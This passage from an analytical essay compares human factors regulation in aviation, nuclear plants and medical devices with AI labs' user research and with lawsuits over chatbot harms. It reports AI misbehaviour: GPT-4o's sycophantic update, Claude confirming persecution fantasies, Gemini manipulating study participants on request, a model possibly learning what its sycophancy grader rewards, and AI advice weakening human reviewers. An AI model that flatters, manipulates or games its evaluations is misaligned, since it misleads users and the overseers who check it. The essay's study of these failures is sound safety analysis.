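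Boeing is the best counterexample, because it put a sizable human factors team on the 757 and 767 about 30 years before the United States had a general rule on pilot error. Perrow thought aircraft makers took more care because airlines could buy from someone else, and because crashes led to independent investigations and lawsuits.

An older rule that required manufacturers to show the FAA that their proposed crew could handle the workload probably helped too. Airlines wanted to fly with two pilots instead of three, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to do workload studies. In a 1984 speech in Hancock's collection, Douglas Harris listed the 757 and 767 among the profession's successes because such studies had confirmed that two pilots were enough.

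This suggests that regulators can get companies to do human factors work without a rule devoted to it, if a company can use the evidence to get an approval it badly wants. The incentive can also backfire. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training for MAX pilots, and it could do so by making the aircraft seem less new.

### The profession's part

Human factors specialists supplied nearly all the methods. Many of the people who wrote and applied the rules were also specialists, but they usually had influence because of who employed them. Chaikin helped merge the military standards as an Army employee, and Carstensen pressed for human factors from inside the FDA.

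The professional societies had much less power. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society had about 4,700 members in 2001 and had barely grown in 15 years, according to William Howell's presidential address that year, in Hancock's collection. Howell said that members wanted the society to take a single position on matters such as federal ergonomics standards for workplaces, but that each group wanted a different one. He asked whether they wished to remain "a relatively ineffectual mutual admiration society". Howell was arguing for opening the society to other disciplines, so he had a reason to describe its condition bleakly, but the membership figures support his description.

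AAMI is a partial exception, since manufacturers apply its standards to medical devices. But it is broader than a human factors society, and its standards matter more because the FDA recognizes them.

Some earlier presidents envied lawyers' influence. In 1969 H. McIlvaine Parsons called it ironic that the car safety campaigner Ralph Nader had come from law rather than human factors. In 1992 Kenneth Laughery told members that regulation and litigation might be their most powerful allies. He quoted a colleague's remark that specialists "watch with wonder and awe" as lawyers achieve through the courts what the specialists could not.

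Lawsuits hardly appear in the official reasons for the four sets of rules. They may have contributed indirectly by making accidents more expensive, but these histories can't show how much.

### Organized pilots

Airline pilots are operators, but they have a union that can stop an airline from flying. If Perrow was right about who bears the consequences, airlines and their suppliers should have given human factors more attention than other companies did.

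The pilots influenced the size of the crew. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, Boeing required three people in the first 737s partly because of the union's policy. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* reports that United Airlines received its first 737 in 1968 and had to fly the type with a crew of three until 1981.

In August 1980 the FAA certified another airliner, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The union objected and threatened a walkout for 2 March 1981. It called off the walkout after an agreement that led to a presidential task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. President Reagan appointed the members on 5 March and gave them 120 days.

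The union told the task force that the FAA had measured workload badly because it had left out mental effort, relied on test pilots, and not tried the worst combinations of problems. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had cut the workload and that a third person with too little to do could be a distraction.

The union lost its case against two-pilot crews. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) found that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that two-person crews had at least as good a safety record as three-person crews. But it also recommended better ways for pilots to rate workload and asked the FAA to consider adding airline pilots to its certification teams.

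Decades after this advice, test pilots were again standing in for airline pilots on the 737 MAX, and that changed only with the 2020 Act. The union could get a president to order a review of human factors evidence within days, but it could not get the review's recommendations made into rules.

The episode partly supports Perrow, since pilots got a hearing that boiler crews never would have. But adding a third seat does not necessarily make a cockpit better, and the union had jobs to protect, although McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea that this was its only motive.

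Perrow's theory fits medical devices less well. Nurses and patients suffer the consequences of a confusing pump, but in the accounts of how the FDA's rules came about, they play no role like that of the pilots' union. Yet human factors now has a stronger formal place in devices that need FDA review than in most industries. The military doesn't fit fully either, since the services wrote the first standards even though soldiers cannot strike. The theory is better at explaining why the services then bought tanks with hatches too small for a soldier in winter clothing.

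### Whether good design pays for itself

If good design saved companies money, they would eventually adopt it without rules. Hal Hendrick made the best-known case that it does save money in 1996, in the speech on economics in Hancock's collection. In one of his many examples, the tractor maker Deere had reduced back injuries by 83% since 1979. In another, the telephone company NYNEX tested a new workstation before buying it, found that operators were 4% slower on it, and avoided a loss of $2.4 million a year.

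Hendrick's most impressive figures are for the third brake light on cars. In a trial with Washington taxis, the light cut rear-end collisions by half. The government then required it on new cars built after 1985 and projected savings of $910 million a year in property damage. Hendrick compared this with the $5 million cost of the research and rulemaking, but he left out what buyers paid for the lights.

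Car makers fitted the brake light under a federal standard, and the savings went to drivers and their insurers. That makes it a strange example of design that pays for itself. Deere and NYNEX would keep what they saved, so they had a reason to act on their own. Hendrick's examples therefore fit Perrow's theory that good design pays but a company will pursue it voluntarily only if the company itself benefits.

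Hendrick also chose successes, though one of his examples includes a comparison. Seven manufacturers sent staff to a one-day ergonomics course, and six put the training into practice. Strain injuries at those six fell from 131 in the six months before the course to 42 in a six-month period ending a year and a half later. At the seventh, they rose from 12 to 25. But the companies decided whether to take part, and managers who cared enough to do so may have made other improvements.

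Hendrick asked why employers weren't "banging down our doors". He blamed incompetent consultants, the belief that ergonomics is common sense, appeals to do the right thing, and his colleagues' failure to document savings. Better documentation would help persuade managers whose companies stand to gain, but it would do little to persuade a manufacturer whose customers bear the cost.

### Whether mandates record what companies already do

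A more skeptical view is that rules merely record what the best companies already do. The FAA itself said that its 2013 rule would not affect the industry's design practices. Boeing's work on the 757 and 767 also suggests that good practice can come long before a rule.

For large airliner manufacturers in 2013, this is mostly right, though European regulators had already changed what those companies had to prove.

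The skeptical view that rules only recorded existing habits fails for nuclear plants, where some operators had been fixing the controls themselves with paint. Medical devices are a mixed case. Some companies were probably doing human factors work before the design controls took effect, so the rule may have recorded what they already did, but it also allowed the FDA to require that work of the rest.

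### When the remedy makes the problem worse

Human factors specialists have also criticized their own field's remedies. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that training, procedures, design and automation can all worsen the problems they are meant to solve. They take the idea from psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that designers automate what they can and leave operators, often with little support, to do the tasks the designers could not figure out how to automate.

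Their argument starts from the difference between work as a designer imagines it and work as people do it. Some difference always remains because no one can foresee every situation, and people make up for it by improvising. If an organization treats improvisation as error and trains or restricts people until they stop, it removes what was keeping the system running.

One of Hollnagel and Dekker's examples is a study of monitors in operating rooms. Before each operation, staff had to connect cables, label channels, reset sensors and rearrange the display just to follow a patient's blood pressure. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen. Another is MCAS, which Hollnagel and Dekker describe as software meant to smooth over the differences between the 737 MAX and earlier 737s. MCAS left pilots facing an emergency that nobody had told them could happen.

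Perrow had reported something similar at sea, where better navigation and collision-avoidance aids had not reduced accidents and mariners talked about "radar assisted collisions". Americans responded by adding automation, while Europeans began designing equipment for the whole bridge crew and training junior officers to question senior ones.

Hollnagel and Dekker go too far when they say that a design inevitably fails to solve the problem it was meant to address. Software that automatically shifts a car into Park solves much of the problem of drivers forgetting to do so. The 737 MAX is also mixed evidence for their claim, because Boeing never put MCAS through the human factors review that might have exposed its flaws.

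But Hollnagel and Dekker are right that a company can satisfy a rule requiring checklists and procedures without anyone watching people work. The FDA's validation test is less open to this objection, since it requires a manufacturer to watch nurses use the pump while a telephone rings. Hollnagel and Dekker would have researchers ask workers about "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do", which is similar to what Fitts and Jones asked pilots in the 1940s.

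### A Navy steam plant as a check

All four industries ended up with binding rules, so comparing them can't show which force made the difference. An accident came before the rules in two of them, but to judge whether accidents help produce rules, we would need to count the industries that had accidents and never got rules.

Perrow describes one place where human factors stayed marginal. The Navy gave about 100 ships a new steam propulsion system that roughly doubled the pressure, to 1,200 pounds per square inch. Human factors engineers had no visible part in the design. Six people ran a plant that spanned four decks, and one of them carried messages because noise made the loudspeakers unreliable. Valves had the wrong labels, and diagrams did not match the equipment. Sailors needed a ladder and a flashlight to read some of the gauges. In five years there were 37 serious boiler explosions,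 which caused a few serious injuries but no deaths.

Most of the forces in the table were present. There were repeated accidents, the buyer could have refused the design, and the Navy had employed human factors specialists since the 1940s. But the sailors had no union, and Perrow mentions no outside regulator. After bad publicity and a critical report from an independent panel, an admiral agreed to "recommend" that designers of the next ships consider using one of the Navy's human factors groups, which could spare eight people.

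The case suggests that accidents and a powerful buyer are not enough unless the buyer uses its power. It is weak evidence for the rest of Perrow's theory, because he already knew about the steam plant when he wrote the theory. He also gives no date for the design, which may be older than MIL-STD-1472, and no count of explosions on ships with the older, lower-pressure system.

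## OpenAI's sycophantic model update and the place of human-AI interaction research in labs

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, so it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had sensed before the release that something was off. Their concern was based on an impression, like that of the specialist who first complained about the Boeing 767's stiff knobs, whereas the case for releasing the update was based on numbers.

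OpenAI published two explanations of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post, mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the training, the tests and the decision to launch. In the blog post *2nd May 2025*, software developer Willison (2025) called the first explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Unlike the reports on the 737 MAX, neither explanation came from an outside investigator.

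### How several improvements added up to flattery

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

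The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal prefers a candid answer and users prefer a flattering one.

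| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one under the first set of weights and lower under the second, although neither answer has changed. A change in weights can therefore reward flattery without anyone intending it.

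OpenAI did not publish its real weights. It called this explanation an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part". The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

### Why OpenAI launched the update

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before a release.

- **Offline evaluations** score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. They generally looked good.
- **A/B tests** give the new model to a small number of users and compare their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it.
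- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
- **Expert testing**, which staff called "vibe checks", had experienced model designers talk to the model at length. Some said that its behavior felt slightly off.

The testers did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no release test for it. Some of its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model echoes its user, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

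The good A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to evaluate it. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a test.

OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and its testers' unease, and it went with the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call". The decision was harder at the time than it looks now, since a company that stopped every release because somebody felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have asked the testers what bothered them and built a test for it, which would probably have taken much less work than withdrawing the update.

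OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did next

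In its second post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

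OpenAI followed through on the sycophancy tests with its next major model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model in August, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In offline tests, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% in conversations with free users and 75% in those with paying users. The offline score may have fallen partly because the model learned what its grader rewards. The A/B result is more convincing because it came from real conversations, though OpenAI described it as preliminary.

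In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it would also add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced test sets for both.

In August 2026, OpenAI released new default models for ChatGPT despite a worse result on self-harm in one set of tests. *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes these tests, in which simulated users hold long and deliberately difficult conversations with a model. In the self-harm tests, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses violated policy, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference was statistically significant, but noted that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different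 results.

This resembles April 2025, when one check gave a warning and a trial on users was reassuring. But the process had improved, because the later trial looked for bad responses instead of counting approval, and OpenAI published the disagreement on the day of the release. The simulated conversations were also meant to be much harder than normal use.

But a trial on ordinary users is a weak way to check for rare events. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A week-long trial on 100,000 people would include about 150 such users, and a model that usually responds well would fail only a few of them. OpenAI did not give the size of its trial, so it is hard to judge how reassuring the results are.

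The August document also has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the tests without publishing the results, but outsiders can no longer track the score it introduced after the sycophantic update. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

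### Liking a model and being well served by it

Labs do two kinds of research on users that are easy to confuse. Product research measures whether people like a model and keep using it, while safety research studies how the model affects them. The April A/B tests were product research. The FDA's validation test for a medical device is closer to safety research, since a nurse may like an infusion pump and still set the wrong dose on it.

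The two can point in opposite directions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It looked for three ways a conversation might leave a person worse off: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgments with the model's, or leading them to act against their own values. Claude confirmed some users' fantasies of persecution, and for others it wrote complete romantic messages that they apparently sent word for word. A few came back regretting it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

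Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also tested a preference model, a program that stands in for human raters during training. It sometimes scored the riskier answers higher, even though its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones.

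This is the best evidence that the problem behind the April 2025 failure extends beyond OpenAI, because it comes from a different lab and model. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what someone did next. Risky conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the sample includes only people who chose to give feedback, and the kinds of people who did so may have changed.

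### A month of ChatGPT

OpenAI had studied emotional use of ChatGPT before the April update, in a joint project with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's experiment. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation.

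People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Fang and colleagues didn't assign people to talk for longer, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT was the cause. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose month went badly may have turned to ChatGPT more.

For the same amount of daily use, people in the voice groups did somewhat better than those who typed. The effects were small, the largest being a coefficient of –0.11 for emotional dependence with the engaging voice, on a scale from 1 to 5. But the engaging voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect. Since every group used a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

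*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the other half of the project, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most of the people sampled used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. A typical A/B test gives an average over all users, which can easily hide what is happening to that small group.

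### Users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning. The company warned that these estimates could change a lot. Based on the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite, roughly 560,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million show signs of each of the other two, with some overlap.

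These numbers describe ChatGPT's users but don't measure how it affects them. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. A product with this many users will reach many people in crisis even if it harms none of them.

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve the model's answers. In difficult conversations, psychiatrists and psychologists found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. For mental health conversations, they found a drop of 39%, while the automated grader's ratings implied a drop of almost nine-tenths. The grader rated 92% of the new model's responses as compliant, against 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. The figures don't have to match, because the clinicians' baseline was GPT-4o, but a gap this wide is a reason to keep clinicians involved. The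 clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so no grader can agree with all of them.

### Google's manipulation experiments

Google DeepMind has tested how Gemini 3 Pro affects people when someone sets it up to influence them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with a model that had a hidden goal, while others read cards that favored one side. Everyone then rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, including with money.

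In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive. The model could manipulate on request, and it changed some people's beliefs and behavior. Results differed between subjects and between countries. The most useful finding for safety testing is that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether the model changed anyone's mind. A lab that only counts manipulative phrases in transcripts could therefore misjudge the model's effect on people.

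Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have changed their mind for good reasons. A live conversation is also more engaging than a set of cards, regardless of the tactics used. Still, this study comes closer to a validation test than any of the other lab studies, because real people made decisions with the model and researchers recorded what they did.

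### People as overseers

Labs also rely on people to rate models' answers for training and to check whether a model has behaved dangerously. These judges tend to favor answers that agree with them, and they make more mistakes when they are short of time. In April 2025, ChatGPT's users were in effect the judges, and the model learned from their preference for agreement.

Research on human-AI interaction is directly relevant to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. If people are part of the safety system, labs need to test how well the person and the AI perform together, not just separately, because a reviewer who copies the AI's mistakes doesn't make the system safer.

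*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) measured complementarity, which means that people and AI make different mistakes and so could do better together than either could alone. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They compared the most common answer from three people with the answer from Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models.

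| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and people on 62.5%. If a perfect referee always picked the right answer when either side had it, the score would rise to

65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%

The 12.7% is what people could add. The researchers tried to capture it in two ways, and neither worked reliably.

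First, they gave people AI help. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but this small change hid two large ones. On questions that Sonnet got right, people improved by 7.3 points. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Weighting each change by its share of the questions gives

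(0.653 × 7.3) + (0.347 × –16.1) ≈ –0.8 points

People had become better at agreeing with Sonnet when it was right but much worse at catching its mistakes, which is the main reason to involve them. Their useful corrections fell from 12.7% of all questions to about 7%. Another kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split each task into parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but also made people worse at catching Gemini's errors.

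Second, they tried rules that decided whether to take the person's answer or the model's, using signals such as how confident each was. Across 260 combinations, even the best rule in each scored an average of 0.3 points lower than always taking the answer of whichever was better overall.

The raters were crowd workers paid $15 for about an hour, and trained safety staff might resist bad advice better. The researchers also chose tasks that are hard for models, and they describe their results as comparisons between conditions, not proof that the help caused the errors. They list the lack of an ethics review and an explicit consent procedure as a limitation. Even so, a lab that plans to rely on AI-assisted reviewers should want to know whether its own reviewers show the same pattern. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, or asking for their judgment before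 they see any advice.

### How central the work is

The labs' user studies and system cards don't show what share of a lab's staff, budget or publications human-AI interaction research accounts for, or how that share has changed as labs reorganized. Those figures would be the obvious measure of the research's standing, but any claim about them would be guesswork.

Author lists and page counts give small clues to the place of this research in labs. Google DeepMind's manipulation paper has 12 authors. OpenAI supplied four of the 11 authors on its project with MIT, and Anthropic supplied two of the four on its study of Claude. In OpenAI's August 2026 document, the simulated conversations about mental health take up about a page, while the assessments of dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement take up about 13. Page counts are a crude measure, and some subjects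 need more explanation than others. Some of the work also happens outside the labs. The University of Washington's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026) announced a $100,000 gift from Google for a study of safeguards for people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Shi and colleagues list no frontier lab among their affiliations.

The labs can make a good case that human-AI interaction research is already central to their work. They have used human feedback to train chatbots for years. OpenAI made reducing sycophancy a training goal within months of its sycophantic update. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 showed less sycophancy, less unhealthy emotional reliance and over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but acknowledged that the company's safeguards sometimes fell short. Anthropic published findings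 that reflect badly on its own product. Labs can also study millions of real conversations, which no maker of infusion pumps could do in 1996, and they can replace a bad model in a day, while Boeing could not replace an aircraft that quickly.

Labs can fix a released model quickly, which justifies lighter checks before release than an airliner needs. Quick fixes help less when harm builds slowly or happens in private. Users noticed the April model's flattery because it was blatant, but a model that made people slightly more dependent on it each month might get good ratings the whole time.

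### The four tests applied to labs

This is the public evidence on the four tests of whether human-AI interaction research has a formal place in labs. It leaves out the lawsuits and chatbot laws that have begun to put pressure on labs.

| Test | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding text | Its own promises and policies | Its own safety framework | None in its study of Claude |
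| Named staff | Researchers, model designers and outside clinicians, with no public sign-off role | A research team, and an ethics committee with independent academics in the chair | Researchers, with no public sign-off role |
| Required evidence | Standard tests for emotional reliance and mental health, mostly with simulated users | Experiments with people, reported for Gemini 3 Pro | A study of conversations after release |
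| Power to delay | Promised in 2025, with no public pass mark for these tests | Unclear what result would stop a release | Not shown by the study |

All three labs fall short on the first test, because a company can rewrite its own policy at any time. They do better on staff and evidence. Google DeepMind has the strongest link between research on people and a release, since it reported the manipulation results under its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to judge severe risks. Anthropic's column contains little, partly because Sharma and colleagues were studying users, not describing how the company approves its models.

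The power to delay a release is the hardest test to judge from outside. System cards describe released models, so a model that failed and was never released would not appear in them. But the August 2026 release shows that a significant decline on a self-harm test was not enough by itself to stop OpenAI.

OpenAI has shown that it can set strict requirements for using a model when it thinks the danger is serious enough. It required GPT-6 Astra to pass what it calls "blocking alignment evaluations" before staff could use the model widely as a coding agent, and it paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. It introduced these controls because of what the model might do to computer systems.

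## Lawsuits and laws about how AI systems affect their users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer. He had started using the app in April 2023, just after turning 14, and died in February 2024. Other families have since sued chatbot makers over deaths and delusions, and several governments have passed or proposed laws on how chatbots treat their users.

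### What a court decided about Character.AI

Garcia's complaint alleged that Character.AI had designed its characters to seem like real people, and even lovers, in order to manipulate users like Setzer (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, though not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This helps plaintiffs because, under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without proof that it was careless. Conway also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying technology and computing power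 while knowing the risks.

At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a case. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. Character.AI has since settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no jury answered either question.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

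In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Two months later Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The quote doesn't show how much of the trouble came from lawsuits, and an executive might prefer to blame legal problems rather than the business.

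Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for the sale of Character.ai, mainly to protect users' data. In early November, Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard sale contract omitted all nine. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million. The buyer will get adult users' accounts and chat histories but no accounts or data from users under 18. The sale still needs the bankruptcy court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

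The lawsuits may have helped push Character.AI to exclude minors from its platform, but nobody had to show that the product was safer for the users who remained.

### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

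OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It blamed Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT, among other things, and wrote that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Fiat Chrysler had responded similarly to the rollaways. A human factors specialist would ask why the chatbot's referrals had not worked.

In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced suits over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib and the psychosis of two adults. It expected these suits to join the coordinated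 proceeding. No court has tried the Habib case, and the group's account of his death gives only one side.

Two other lawsuits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after talking to ChatGPT for months. The administrator of his estate says the chatbot confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him. OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss or pause his estate's federal suit because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. The judge refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

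The judge's reasons show what the plaintiffs will have to prove. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he wrote that a chatbot might encourage delusions in a way that leads to violence against others but not self-harm, or the reverse. OpenAI's duty to warn would also depend on which of those risks it knew or should have known about. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

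Courts can act faster when the remedy is narrow. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A judge soon ordered the company to keep it blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

At least 11 states have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026. Its attorney general's complaint names chief executive Sam Altman personally and alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Texas has sued as well (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and Campbell (2026) reported Oregon's suit on 17 November in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*.

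The plaintiffs in the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. They also allege that OpenAI released models without enough safety testing.

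If the states win on the main claim, OpenAI could respond by testing its chatbot more or by promising less about its safety. A company that stops calling its chatbot safe is harder to sue for deception, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. The private suits over defective design give a stronger incentive to change the product, because careful advertising is no defense against them.

### What research supports

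Like the pilots' stories that Fitts and Jones collected, the complaints can't show how often something goes wrong. But the conversations are in writing, so a transcript can prove that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, though not what the person would have done without the chatbot.

The best evidence of an effect on users comes from experiments on flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better. The researchers assigned people to the versions at random, so the chatbot very likely caused these differences.

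However, evidence about quarrels doesn't establish that chatbots contribute to psychosis or suicide. Neither the OpenAI and MIT experiment nor Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, both described earlier, can show that chatbots have raised the number of suicides.

Chatbots can also help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Those with Therabot improved more. The researchers had built Therabot for treatment and monitored its conversations, so the result is weak evidence about general chatbots, but it is evidence against the idea that talking to a machine about distress is harmful in itself.

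Research supports the claim that a chatbot's manner can change what people believe and intend, and it makes harm to some vulnerable users plausible. It does not establish how many people have become delusional or died because of a chatbot. A jury, however, decides a claim about one person and one product, and juries have already accepted similar claims about social media. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge upheld a verdict against Meta and Google for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted as a child. The case is an imperfect guide to chatbots because those platforms mostly show users what other people have made.

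### Reminders, referrals and reports

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's, known as SB 243, on 1 January 2026. Both cover systems that can keep up something like a relationship with a user. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which could include a general assistant as well as an app sold as a friend.

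| Requirement | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
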